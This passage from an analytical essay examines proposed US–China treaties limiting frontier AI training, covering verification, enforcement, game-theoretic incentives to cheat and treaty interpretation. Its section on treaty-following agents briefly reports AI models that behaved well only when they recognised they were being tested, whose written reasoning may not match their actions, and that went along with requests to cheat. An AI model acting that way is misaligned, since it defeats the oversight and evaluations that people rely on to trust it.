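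| IV | A ban on the largest training runs, and approval and monitoring of smaller ones |
| V | States must move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities |
| VI | Monitoring of chip factories and of sales |
| VII | Checks on what the chips are doing |
| VIII | Limits on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| IX | National agencies to enforce the research limits |
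| X | Shared intelligence, protection for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections |
| XI | Settlement of disputes |
| XII | Sanctions and, in the last resort, targeted force against attempts to build superintelligence |
| XIII | Confidential tests of new models, to keep the thresholds up to date |
| XIV | Amendments, and a review every three years |
| XV | Withdrawal after twelve months' notice |

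This treaty is very demanding by current standards. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times that amount, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. People could keep using existing models. Chip clusters would be supervised if they exceeded the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025.

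The draft scores high on obligation, and its numbers are precise, though the research limits depend on harder judgments about what leads towards superintelligence. It would delegate far more authority to its technical body than governments have given any AI institution, including the power to supervise training runs, pause them and revise many definitions. But this delegation is limited, because the Executive Council acts by consensus and either founding state, the United States or China, could veto the technical body's decisions.

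Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, which include forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead over China and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but that further progress in AI could make it less effective.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its whole draft treaty at once, and suggests that they begin with soft law. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance and keep investing in research on verification. Next, they would negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to check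 compliance, and finally they would put the limits into a binding agreement. The September channel resembles a small part of the second stage, although nobody has announced that it will carry advance notice of training runs.

### A conditional treaty, and treaties in stages

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a treaty that would set a compute threshold and allow development above it under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

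Under the conditional treaty, the pause depends on what the auditors find. Two governments that disagree about the danger could both sign it, the more optimistic one because it expects the audits to go well, but they would have to agree on who decides whether to pause. A signatory would be promising to stop a programme worth many billions of dollars when an institution it doesn't control told it to, and a government unwilling to accept a ban may be just as unwilling to accept that. The conditional treaty requires less restraint at the outset than MIRI's draft, but it relies more on delegation.

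Another approach divides the treaty into stages. States first agree to a framework convention, in which they accept a general aim, create institutions and agree to keep meeting. They then add detailed duties in later treaties called protocols. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol only two years later. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges in 2024.

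Climate change is a less encouraging example than ozone, which supporters prefer to cite. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits on the emissions of rich countries, in 1997. The protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. A framework convention gets states to negotiate and gives them a legal duty to cooperate, but it can't make them agree to expensive commitments. If frontier AI keeps improving at its present speed, a first protocol that took thirteen years to take effect would be useless.

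### Whether a binding treaty would be premature

In September 2026, a week before Xi's visit to Washington, the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that their profession should respond to technology company leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI with urgent international legal efforts to regulate it.

The urgency of limiting frontier AI does not determine which legal form an agreement should take. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has argued that states come to obey international rules by debating them with one another and absorbing them into domestic law. If he is right, lawyers can help before states ratify a treaty, for example by drafting national statutes and pressing governments to explain what their informal promises mean.

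Some opponents of a treaty object to the restraint as much as to its timing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. That objection concerns global institutions and would not necessarily apply to a treaty between two governments.

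One argument for delaying a binding treaty is that nobody yet knows what it should prohibit. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can't foresee the harm a technology will do while it is young enough to control easily, and that by the time they can, it is hard to change. Negotiators who chose a compute limit now might find in three years that developers could reach the same capabilities with far less computation. They might also ban a lot of harmless work. Huw Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, doubted that rival powers would soon accept a strong central institution, and preferred to strengthen the weaker institutions that already exist.

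Scher and colleagues answer that waiting is also risky. They expect monitoring to become harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them, and they fear that AI systems may start to speed up AI research before governments have agreed on anything. If they are right, negotiators who wait for more information may get it too late to use it. Their reply depends on how near superintelligence is, which nobody knows. Waiting too long is still the more dangerous mistake, because states can loosen a limit that proves too strict but may be unable to recover from a disaster.

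The objection that a binding agreement would be premature is fair against a detailed training ban that the parties have no tested way to verify. A and B would have good reason to test inspections first, under an arrangement that either could correct without a new ratification. The objection is much weaker against a binding duty to report serious AI incidents, because A and B could accept one without agreeing on how large a model may be or how near superintelligence is. After the Chernobyl nuclear explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a treaty requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, and it was in force by the end of October.

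## Enforcing limits on frontier AI between states

A state gives up fairly little by agreeing to report AI incidents, but a limit on training would require it to give up something it may badly want, without being sure that its rival has done the same. The objection that treaties are unenforceable is hardest to answer for limits on training, because one state might gain enormously by cheating, hide it for years, and end up too powerful for the other to punish.

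### Cheating that stays hidden

If B needs k years to discover a violation, A receives the temptation payoff T for k years and the punishment payoff P in every later year. With δ again measuring A's patience, cheating is worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ),

while complying is worth R/(1 − δ), as before. Complying therefore pays at least as well when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the longer B takes to find out that A has cheated, the more patient A has to be for cooperation to hold.

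| Years before B finds out | Lowest δ at which A complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

B can also use the formula to calculate how quickly it must catch A cheating. If δ is 0.9 and the temptation T is 5, B has about six and a half years before cheating leaves A better off than complying. If T is 20, B has only about one year. Inspections quick enough for a trade agreement could therefore be much too slow for an agreement on superintelligence.

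### When B can no longer hit back

The formula assumes that B can still hurt A after discovering the violation, by resuming its own training and pushing A's payoff down to P. A few years' lead in AI might remove that power. A could use its systems to disable B's data centres, for instance, or could advance so fast that B never caught up. Call A's yearly payoff in that position W. It takes the place of P, and the condition becomes

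δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − W).

If W is at least as large as R but smaller than T, the right-hand side is at least 1. No δ below 1 can satisfy the condition, so the agreement fails however patient A is. Patience increases the gain from cheating, because a patient state cares more about the years it will spend in the lead. With W = 4 and four years of concealment, cheating is worth about 43 and complying 30 when δ is 0.9, compared with about 404 and 300 when δ is 0.99.

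A can gain from cheating without being certain of winning. Suppose A believes it has a probability q of being beyond B's reach by the time B finds out. Its average yearly payoff from then on is 1 + 3q, which exceeds R when q is above two-thirds, so B's threat to restart the race cannot deter A above that threshold.

Promises of reward have the same weakness. A lagging state might give up its own AI programme in return for a share of the leading state's future benefits. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, points out that the leading state could easily break that promise once the gap in capability had grown large.

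A state that broke an AI treaty might become stronger than everyone who could punish it, which a burglar cannot do with one burglary. This is a better argument for the sceptic than the usual remark that the world has no police.

### If nobody can win the race

Scher and colleagues argue that a state would gain nothing by cheating on a limit, because they expect whoever builds superintelligence to lose control of it. They therefore call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and describe the incentive to cheat as illusory.

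Their reply changes the game's payoffs. Suppose any race carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −100 to each state, and the original payoffs apply otherwise. The expected payoffs from a single round are as follows.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −10, B gets −5.5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets −5.5, B gets −10 | A gets −9.1, B gets −9.1 |

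If B complies, A now does better by complying too, even if the two never deal with each other again. But if B races, A does slightly better by racing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. B needs to convince A that it is complying, but it doesn't need to threaten A. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster even slightly, from 10 percent to 11, A would do better to comply whatever B did.

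The reply applies only to governments that share the fear. With these numbers, a government that puts the risk below about 2 percent gains if it alone cheats, so it faces the original game again. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government might also accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still believe its own engineers could build it safely.

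Fear can also lead a government to race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Frightened governments would need fewer threats to keep them in the agreement, but they would still need good evidence of what their rivals were doing.

### What inspectors would check

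*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Two concern the computing that a state declares. Inspectors must confirm that its models came from the training it described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The other two concern computing it has not declared. Inspectors must account for all the computing done at known data centres, and look for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips big enough for a violation.

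Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to make these checks. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, but the three that rely on people are much closer to use than the three that rely on equipment.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of what they run | Serious unsolved problems; states may have to replace insecure chips |
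| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready; results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
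| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple to start; results depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Possible without the other state's help, but hard for third parties to check |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains a kind of bookkeeping that the equipment would support. A data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. Inspectors rerun some of those jobs, confirm that the results match, and add up the chip-hours. The data centre passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This is difficult because inspectors must rerun the jobs in a place that both governments trust not to leak secrets.

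Another method restricts the connections between chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model together than to answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The groups could still run existing models but could not efficiently train a new one together. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They expected most other methods to need years of research, but argued that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often take the place of those methods.

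By late 2026 engineers had begun building some of the verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot system for rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an incentive to present it favourably, and a rack is far smaller than a national network of data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but so far offers only a schematic design.

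Electricity readings are simpler to collect but hard to interpret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories also believed that the tools needed to slow AI down did not yet exist, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In July 2026 they asked the US government to help develop ways of doing so if necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

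States could still agree to a pause without better verification tools. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres switch back on. Similarly, under the MIRI draft, if the technical body can't confirm what a group of chips is doing, the owner must turn them off and inspectors must check that they stay off. Poor verification therefore means that states lose useful computing, but it doesn't make the treaty impossible.

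### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Switching off known chips doesn't stop anyone from using unknown ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight sets of proposals and concluded that, as the permitted amount of computing fell, the search for hidden facilities would fail first.

A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building of its size. One researcher's program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite test images and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 such chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive outward features.

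Sales records help investigators trace advanced chips, since a few companies make nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't always show which building they are in, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

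An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, and the hundred in the container would pass it in about eight months. Either run would break the treaty without giving A much of a lead, because developers passed that scale some time ago. A run a hundred times larger would take the 10,000 chips about eight months, so a state that wanted to get far ahead would probably need a bigger site, which B is more likely to notice.

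That reassurance may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10²⁶ operations would need slightly more than 10²⁴ four years later. This is why their draft restricts research as well as chips.

Negotiators may be tempted to limit only what they can already detect. War on the Rocks recommends that anyone designing limits on AI study the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection. The treaty was still useful because it ended most testing in the atmosphere. A similar compromise on AI would do less good, since a secret underground data centre can produce a model as dangerous as one from a known data centre.

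### From a complaint to an attack

Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but not what should follow it, which the MIRI draft sets out in Article XI. A state that suspects a violation notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complainant can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the council approves, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring or make the violator give up hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

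These steps have a serious gap. The council approves inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its own council vote to stop it. Copying that rule would be difficult in a council of two, but the draft could at least deny a vote to a state under suspicion. B could still learn something from a refusal, although A might have military secrets to protect that have nothing to do with AI.

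Article XII lets a state act without the council if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the main rules. The state may launch a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, but the action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as trade sanctions, which fall outside AI and so don't restart the race. The state must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and it may not take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise in advance not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Whether an agreement can make such force lawful is a separate question.

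In the game's terms, Article XII is meant to keep A from ever reaching W by having B destroy A's lead before it can protect A. The article would be most credible against a small country with one large data centre and least credible between the two founders, both of which have nuclear weapons. A's promise not to retaliate is only another promise, and A would have to keep it while B was bombing its territory.

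Scher and colleagues cite Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for such action. They also admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the non-proliferation treaty. A threat that a state is unlikely to carry out may still deter its rival somewhat, since the rival can't be sure. But this is more like ordinary deterrence between nuclear powers than like a court enforcing its judgment.

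### A switch that both sides hold

B would have a less violent option if it could stop A's chips remotely. The MIRI draft allows chips to carry a mechanism that lets the Executive Council disable them when it cannot verify compliance, but the council acts by consensus, so A could veto the order. In their notes on states that withdraw, Scher and colleagues mention two stronger mechanisms. The United States and China could install mutual kill switches that let either permanently shut off the other's monitored clusters. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless each of several governments regularly approves their use.

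Either device would change the problem more than better inspection could, because B's power to punish A would no longer depend on how strong A had become, at least while A still relied on those chips. Either could also switch off chips A already has, whereas enforcement by exclusion can only deny A new ones.

The same power could be abused. B could threaten to shut down A's hospitals and banks, which may run on those chips, in an unrelated dispute. Criminals might steal the codes. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but if A is one of them, it could block any action against itself. Approval by a panel of other states might be a workable compromise if both governments trusted it. Scher and colleagues also admit that today's chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner bypass remote monitoring. The switch also works only on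 chips that contain it, so a secret data centre full of older chips would keep running.

### Penalties larger than the gain

In the model Downs and colleagues used, a penalty has to match the violator's gain, which grows while the cheating stays hidden. With the original payoffs and δ at 0.9, A's gain from four years of hidden cheating is worth about 6.9 when discounted to the start. A single penalty at the end of those years would have to reduce A's payoff by about 10.5 to cancel that gain, which equals the benefits of three and a half years of cooperation. If B had only an even chance of catching A, the penalty would have to be at least twice as large, which the law of countermeasures might not allow.

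Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should receive a punishment that outweighs what they gain. He expects the superintelligence itself, rather than other states, to impose it. If governments and the public endorsed the principle widely enough, a future AI would probably learn of it from its training data. A friendly and cooperative AI that discovered its makers had cheated might then punish them or refuse to reward them.

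Manheim's idea is odder than the other proposals, but it addresses the hardest part of the problem, which is that ordinary punishers weaken relative to A as A's lead grows. The punisher he proposes exists only if A's project succeeds, and the more capable that punisher is, the less A can resist it.

The agreement's weakness is that state A will try to build a system loyal to A. Manheim replies that an AI which ignores widely shared commitments would be untrustworthy, and therefore disastrous for its makers too. That may be true, but a government reckless enough to start the project has probably persuaded itself that it can control the result. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives slightly, and making it would require almost nothing.

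### Machines that refuse

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents. A treaty-following agent generally obeys its government but refuses instructions that would breach a named treaty. The article focuses on agents that governments themselves use, for tasks from logistics to intelligence.

Suppose a minister in A tells such an agent to divide a large training run among three military laboratories. Before accepting, the agent writes out its reasoning. It looks for clauses the plan might violate and finds the limit on training. It then considers plausible readings of whether three linked runs count as one, and consults any rulings by a tribunal the treaty has set up. Finally, it estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty accepts, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. To save computing, it could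 use rules of thumb for routine tasks or look up how other agents handled similar cases.

The alternative is an agent that will do anything for its government. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help A, and B could not tell whether A had ordered the breach. Human staff sometimes refuse improper orders or leak them. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines went along with requests to cheat far more often than people did. The verification methods closest to being ready for use depend on staff who might reveal violations. If AI agents take over more of the work, A could run a secret project with fewer people who know about it.

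The proposal makes demanding assumptions about the agents. They must interpret treaties well, and the evidence that they can is mixed. AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition in 2025 earned average to superior marks, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In another experiment, by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described the method for identifying customary law but then did not follow it. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to why it acted. Some models have also behaved well only when they recognised that they were being tested. Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of research could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements, but that doing the same with much more capable systems might be extremely difficult.

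B would also have to know which agents A was using. A could show inspectors a treaty-following model and use a different one for the secret project, or retrain that model after the inspectors left. The proposal might make inspections less intrusive, because inspectors could concentrate on confirming which model was running, but inspections would still be necessary.

The article calls such agents a "self-executing commitment mechanism", but it is less clear whether they would be enforcing law. A device that stops a lorry from going faster than 90 kilometres an hour restrains the driver without applying the speed limit to him. It gives him no rule to obey or break, and it would work the same way if no such law existed. A treaty-following agent is less mechanical, since it reads the treaty, chooses between interpretations and gives the treaty as its reason for refusing. If the treaty required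 A to use such agents and gave them authority to refuse, a refusal would come close to enforcement in Kleinfeld's sense, because a power created by law would bring about what the law requires.

But A can remove the rule from its agents, and they can't prevent this. Building the rule into them is like training soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, which helps an army obey the law but doesn't enforce the law against the state. If A removes the rule, some other part of the agreement has to provide the consequences. The agents are therefore best seen as a strong way for A to comply. They could reassure B in an assurance game, but B should rely on them much less if A really wants to cheat.

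### Regulators who police their own side

A treaty binds A, but private companies carry out most frontier training, so each government would have to apply the limit to its own firms. Domestic law has the enforcement institutions that the sceptic finds missing from international law. If A writes the limit into its own law, officials can search an office, fine a company or send an executive to prison. Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each state to have an agency that penalises forbidden research heavily enough to deter it. The state can ultimately use physical force against a company, but this enforcement does not extend to the government that runs the agency.

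The United States has not given any federal agency the job of enforcing limits on frontier AI. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a framework under which developers may voluntarily submit certain models for up to 30 days of government review before release. Various officials would carry out the reviews, and the framework did not clearly define which models it covered, according to a person familiar with a briefing on it. In late September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards, including independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. This agreement was also voluntary, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). A company that exceeded a treaty's limit would face no penalty under either arrangement.

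Legislation could fix that, but not the regulator's divided loyalty. Suppose A's agency discovers that a domestic company has secretly trained a model far above the limit. Reporting the violation would lose A a valuable system and embarrass it in front of B, while staying quiet would let A keep the system and later say it knew nothing. The agency could also do its job badly without being told to, by hiring too few inspectors or accepting whatever the companies tell it. B would then find it harder to justify punishing A for a violation, because there would be no clear decision behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

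Article IX partly addresses this by allowing American and Chinese auditors to work inside high-risk organisations in each other's countries and to interview researchers. One domestic model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two permanent inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, though they work for the same country as the plant's owners. Some of the 1,200 laboratory staff who signed the July statement might also report a violation, since they evidently worry about the pace of AI. But telling a foreign government that your own has broken a treaty is much harder than signing a public letter, so B would have more reason to rely on them if the agreement protected whistleblowers and offered them asylum, as the MIRI draft does.

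## Who decides what an AI agreement means

Before state B can justify punishing state A for a training run, it has to show that the run broke the agreement. A replies that the limit never covered military laboratories. Sceptics expect serious disputes between states to end this way, with each state insisting on its own reading and nobody to decide between them. Constitutional law has a milder form of this problem, because many constitutional questions never reach a court either.

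The charge of indeterminacy covers several problems. A treaty's words may be vague. They may be clear enough, but with nobody who has the authority to tell A that it is wrong. Or a rule that made sense when the parties signed it may have become useless as the technology changed. Better drafting helps a good deal with vague words, but it can't by itself give anyone the authority to rule on whether a party has read the treaty correctly.

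### How lawyers read a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret a treaty. Under Article 31, the reader must interpret the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes. The reader must also consider any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice that shows a common understanding. If the parties meant a word in a special sense, that sense prevails. Article 32 allows the reader to consult the negotiating record to confirm the resulting interpretation, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 produces an unclear or absurd result.

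Suppose the pact forbids each state to let "anyone on its territory" train a model above the limit, and A claims that "anyone" means only private companies. The ordinary meaning of the word includes soldiers. If another article exempts military sites from routine inspection but not from the limit, the context also counts against A. The purpose does too, because a dangerous model is no safer when an army owns it. If B also finds that A's negotiators asked for a military exemption and gave it up, A would have very little left to argue.

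The MIRI draft would prevent this argument. Under Article IV, each state promises neither to conduct forbidden training runs itself nor to permit them. The limit still applies at sensitive sites, although the draft allows less intrusive checks there because Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring.

Article 33 deals with treaties in more than one language. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably have English and Chinese texts of equal authority. The reader presumes that both texts mean the same thing. If a difference remains after applying the other rules, the reader chooses the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. The International Court of Justice did this in 2001, after Arizona had executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, despite the court's order to wait. The English text of the court's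 statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French wording is closer to "must". The court held that its orders were binding, because it could not do its job if states were free to ignore them.

### Why no court can simply take the case

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both consent. They can send it a particular dispute, or sign a treaty with a clause that refers disputes to the court. A state can also make a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. Fewer than half of UN members have made such a declaration, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one in force. If an AI treaty between the United States and China didn't mention a court, neither state could take the other to one without its consent.

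Neither the United States nor China has a good record of accepting unwelcome rulings from international judges. In 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over its support for rebels. After the court decided that it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part in the case, ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. China accepted compulsory arbitration of some disputes when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and it rejected the tribunal's 2016 award as void. A court clause in an AI treaty would still be useful because third countries could rely on the ruling, but neither country should assume that the other would obey it.

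Arms control treaties have usually relied on joint commissions instead. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission in which their diplomats met privately to discuss unclear terms and suspicious conduct. Any agreement they reached there about a treaty's meaning carried legal weight, because Article 31 requires interpreters to take such agreements into account. The parties can therefore always settle what their treaty means by agreeing, but a dispute between them can remain unresolved.

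The 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences banned the development and testing of space-based systems. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ban did not cover testing of systems based on new technology, such as lasers. The Soviet Union rejected this reading, and so did leading members of the US Senate, who said it was not the treaty they had approved. No court ever ruled on the dispute. The administration kept its tests within the older reading as a matter of policy, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading. The treaty survived the dispute mainly because the senators who objected controlled the money for the tests.

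### A limit overtaken by better methods

The compute thresholds in the MIRI draft are meant to leave less room for such arguments. The main limit is 10²⁴ operations. The draft also bans further training above 10²³ operations on models that existed before the treaty, because 50 to 100 models had already passed the main limit by mid-2025 and their owners had released many of them openly. Any run above 10²² operations needs advance approval. The draft counts operations in either a standard format or the format used, whichever gives the higher number, so developers can't lower their total by using less precise arithmetic.

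Suppose A and B are the draft treaty's two founding members. Two years after the treaty takes effect, a company in A asks to train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations. The company reports its code and data, and inspectors from both states approve the run. Because methods have improved, the model is as capable as one that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began. B complains that A now has the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent. A answers that the company stayed under the limit.

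A is right on the text. Article I forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", but only "as described in this Agreement", and the Agreement describes them with numbers. A treaty's purpose can help a lawyer choose between two meanings of a word, but it can't lower 10²⁴ to 10²³. B would have a stronger argument that the company broke the separate limits on research. Above 10²² operations, developers may use only techniques on an approved list. But improvements made before the treaty, or new combinations of approved techniques, might produce such a model without anyone breaking those limits.

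If B pressed its complaint, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, where A and B each have a veto. B's better remedy is to get the threshold lowered. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so A could stop it from becoming permanent.

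Even this procedure is unclear. Another clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, so A might claim that it can cancel the emergency change on the first day. B would reply that the thirty-day rule was written for exactly this case and would be pointless if A could do that. B has the better reading under Article 31, but the draft doesn't clearly authorize anyone to rule for B over A's objection.

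More importantly, B's inspectors must approve every run above 10²² operations, and they can refuse the company's next request even if the threshold stays the same. Either founder can therefore block a large run. Under the draft, if the two disagree about what is safe, the run doesn't happen by default.

However, developers need no approval below 10²² operations. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model as capable as one at the original limit would soon need very little computing.

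| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed to match an original 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

Soon after the fourth year, a developer could train such a model without telling anyone. It would take about a week on sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computing as about two years of ordinary progress. The research limits are meant to slow this progress. If they fail, A and B will have to agree to lower the approval threshold, so either can block the change.

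### A number or a standard

The draft also contains a standard, which is a rule that leaves its user to judge each case. It defines superintelligence as an AI so superior to humans in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Most people would understand this definition, but nobody could safely test whether a model meets it. Two governments could disagree in good faith about the same model, and a court that waited for proof might be too late to prevent the destruction.

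Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing is used to train it. They chose to limit computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so B has to prove only that A exceeded a numerical limit. The draft does not presume that a run below the limit is safe.

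Numerical limits can also be disputed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. Nobody disagreed about what the limit meant, but in the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, while many seismologists thought the officials were misjudging how Soviet rock carried the shock waves. The MIRI draft leaves room for disputes about what to count. It limits each further training run on an older model to 10²³ operations, but does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together toward that limit. It clearly counts reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, but it is less clear whether it counts computing used beforehand to generate practice material.

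Definitions can also be too broad. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI might cover a spellchecker. They kept it broad because a treaty that covered only machine learning would encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence.

A fixed number suits states that distrust each other and have no common judge, since they can settle most cases by measuring. It works badly when the measured quantity no longer tracks the danger. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online version of the text, calls its figures best guesses and suggests that a real treaty might leave such details out. Countries that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty settled the details of inspection in separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

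A badly chosen numerical threshold would do less harm under the conditional treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, because setting it too low would only cause some unnecessary audits. But the auditors would still have to apply a standard, namely whether a risk is acceptable.

### When a limit should be relaxed

A limit may also remain in force after the danger has passed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied how states might decide that they can safely raise or remove a limit. He proposed and ranked four criteria for a good test. First, it should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. Second, it should preserve sovereignty by leaving a state some way out if its view of the risks changes. Third, it should be verifiable, so that everyone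 can tell when the parties have met it. Fourth, it should have precedent in treaties that worked.

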